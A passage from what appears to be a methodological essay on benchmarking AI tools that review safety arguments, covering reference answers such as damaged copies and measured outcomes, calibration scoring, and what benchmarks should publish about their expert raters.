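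Comparing two versions of a document also gives a reference answer about adequacy that does not depend on an expert's verdict. Removing necessary evidence from a safety argument makes it weaker, even if nobody knows whether the original was adequate. A tool that rates the damaged copy higher is therefore wrong. However, the comparison does not establish how strong an argument must be to be adequate.

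### Matching the design to the question

Measured outcomes can also replace expert labels. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models plan experiments. A model designs experiments for one of eight open-ended research problems, and a separate program, the same for every model, writes the code and reports the results. The score depends on how much computing the experiments need to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

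An answer key built from expert preferences could not have shown this so directly, because the experts' own labels would define what is right. The result is consistent with the low scores on research proposals, because Opus 5.5 was not among the 19 models in the August test, and running a series of experiments on a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing which problem to work on.

Each of the four possible reference answers for a safety case suits a different design:

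| Reference answer | Suitable designs | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system is safe | Measured outcomes, such as tests, simulations and operating records | Whether the conditions resemble real use |
| Whether the argument is adequate | Original and damaged copies; adjudicated verdicts with a stated threshold and standard of proof | Whether the original was adequate, and which threshold to use |
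| A list of hazards or flaws | Planted flaws for recall; expert review of everything else the tool reports | Whether the extra reports are real, and which entries match |
| A rating of risk or confidence | The spread of several experts' answers, or a set of accepted ratings; elicitation when the rating is an estimate | Which differences are slips and which are defensible |

Confidence is a special case because two assessors with different information can reasonably have different confidence in the same claim. A scorer can instead check, across many claims, whether about 90% of those given 90% confidence turned out to be true. This works only for claims that someone can later verify, such as "the clamp will pass the next test".

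A single benchmark of pump arguments could combine several designs, using planted flaws to measure recall, a panel to judge the tool's other objections, and a spread of severity ratings to test how it rates risks. Averaging the results into one score would be a mistake, because a tool that finds most of the flaws but rates risks badly could look the same as one with the opposite strengths.

### What a benchmark should publish about its raters

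A reader can estimate a ceiling, or decide that no ceiling makes sense, only with information about the people behind the key. A benchmark for safety documents should publish at least the following:

- How many raters there were, how many judged each item, and how many of the final labels each one supplied.
- Their experience with this type of system, how the researchers recruited them, and any connection with the tool or the documents.
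- What they read, how long they had, and whether they could ask questions or consult other sources.
- The exact question, including the threshold for acceptable risk, the standard of proof and the rule for treating two entries as the same.
- Every rater's answer before discussion, any revised answer, and who talked to whom.
- Raw agreement and a suitable chance-corrected figure, both for all the items and for those left after filtering.
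- How many items each filter removed, with some examples.
- Who settled the disputes, and the tool's score on the disputed items alone.
- The scores of a human expert who did not help to write the key and of a trivial tool, such as one that always gives the most common answer.

Much of this takes almost no extra work, because the researchers already have the data. Baig and colleagues report the number of labels from each researcher and the agreement at every level of confidence, so an outsider can see that one person wrote 41% of the key and that discussion alone did not raise agreement. The individual answers are the most valuable item on the list, because they let other researchers apply a different filter, accept a wider set of answers or remove a rater who misunderstood the question, without finding ten more experts.
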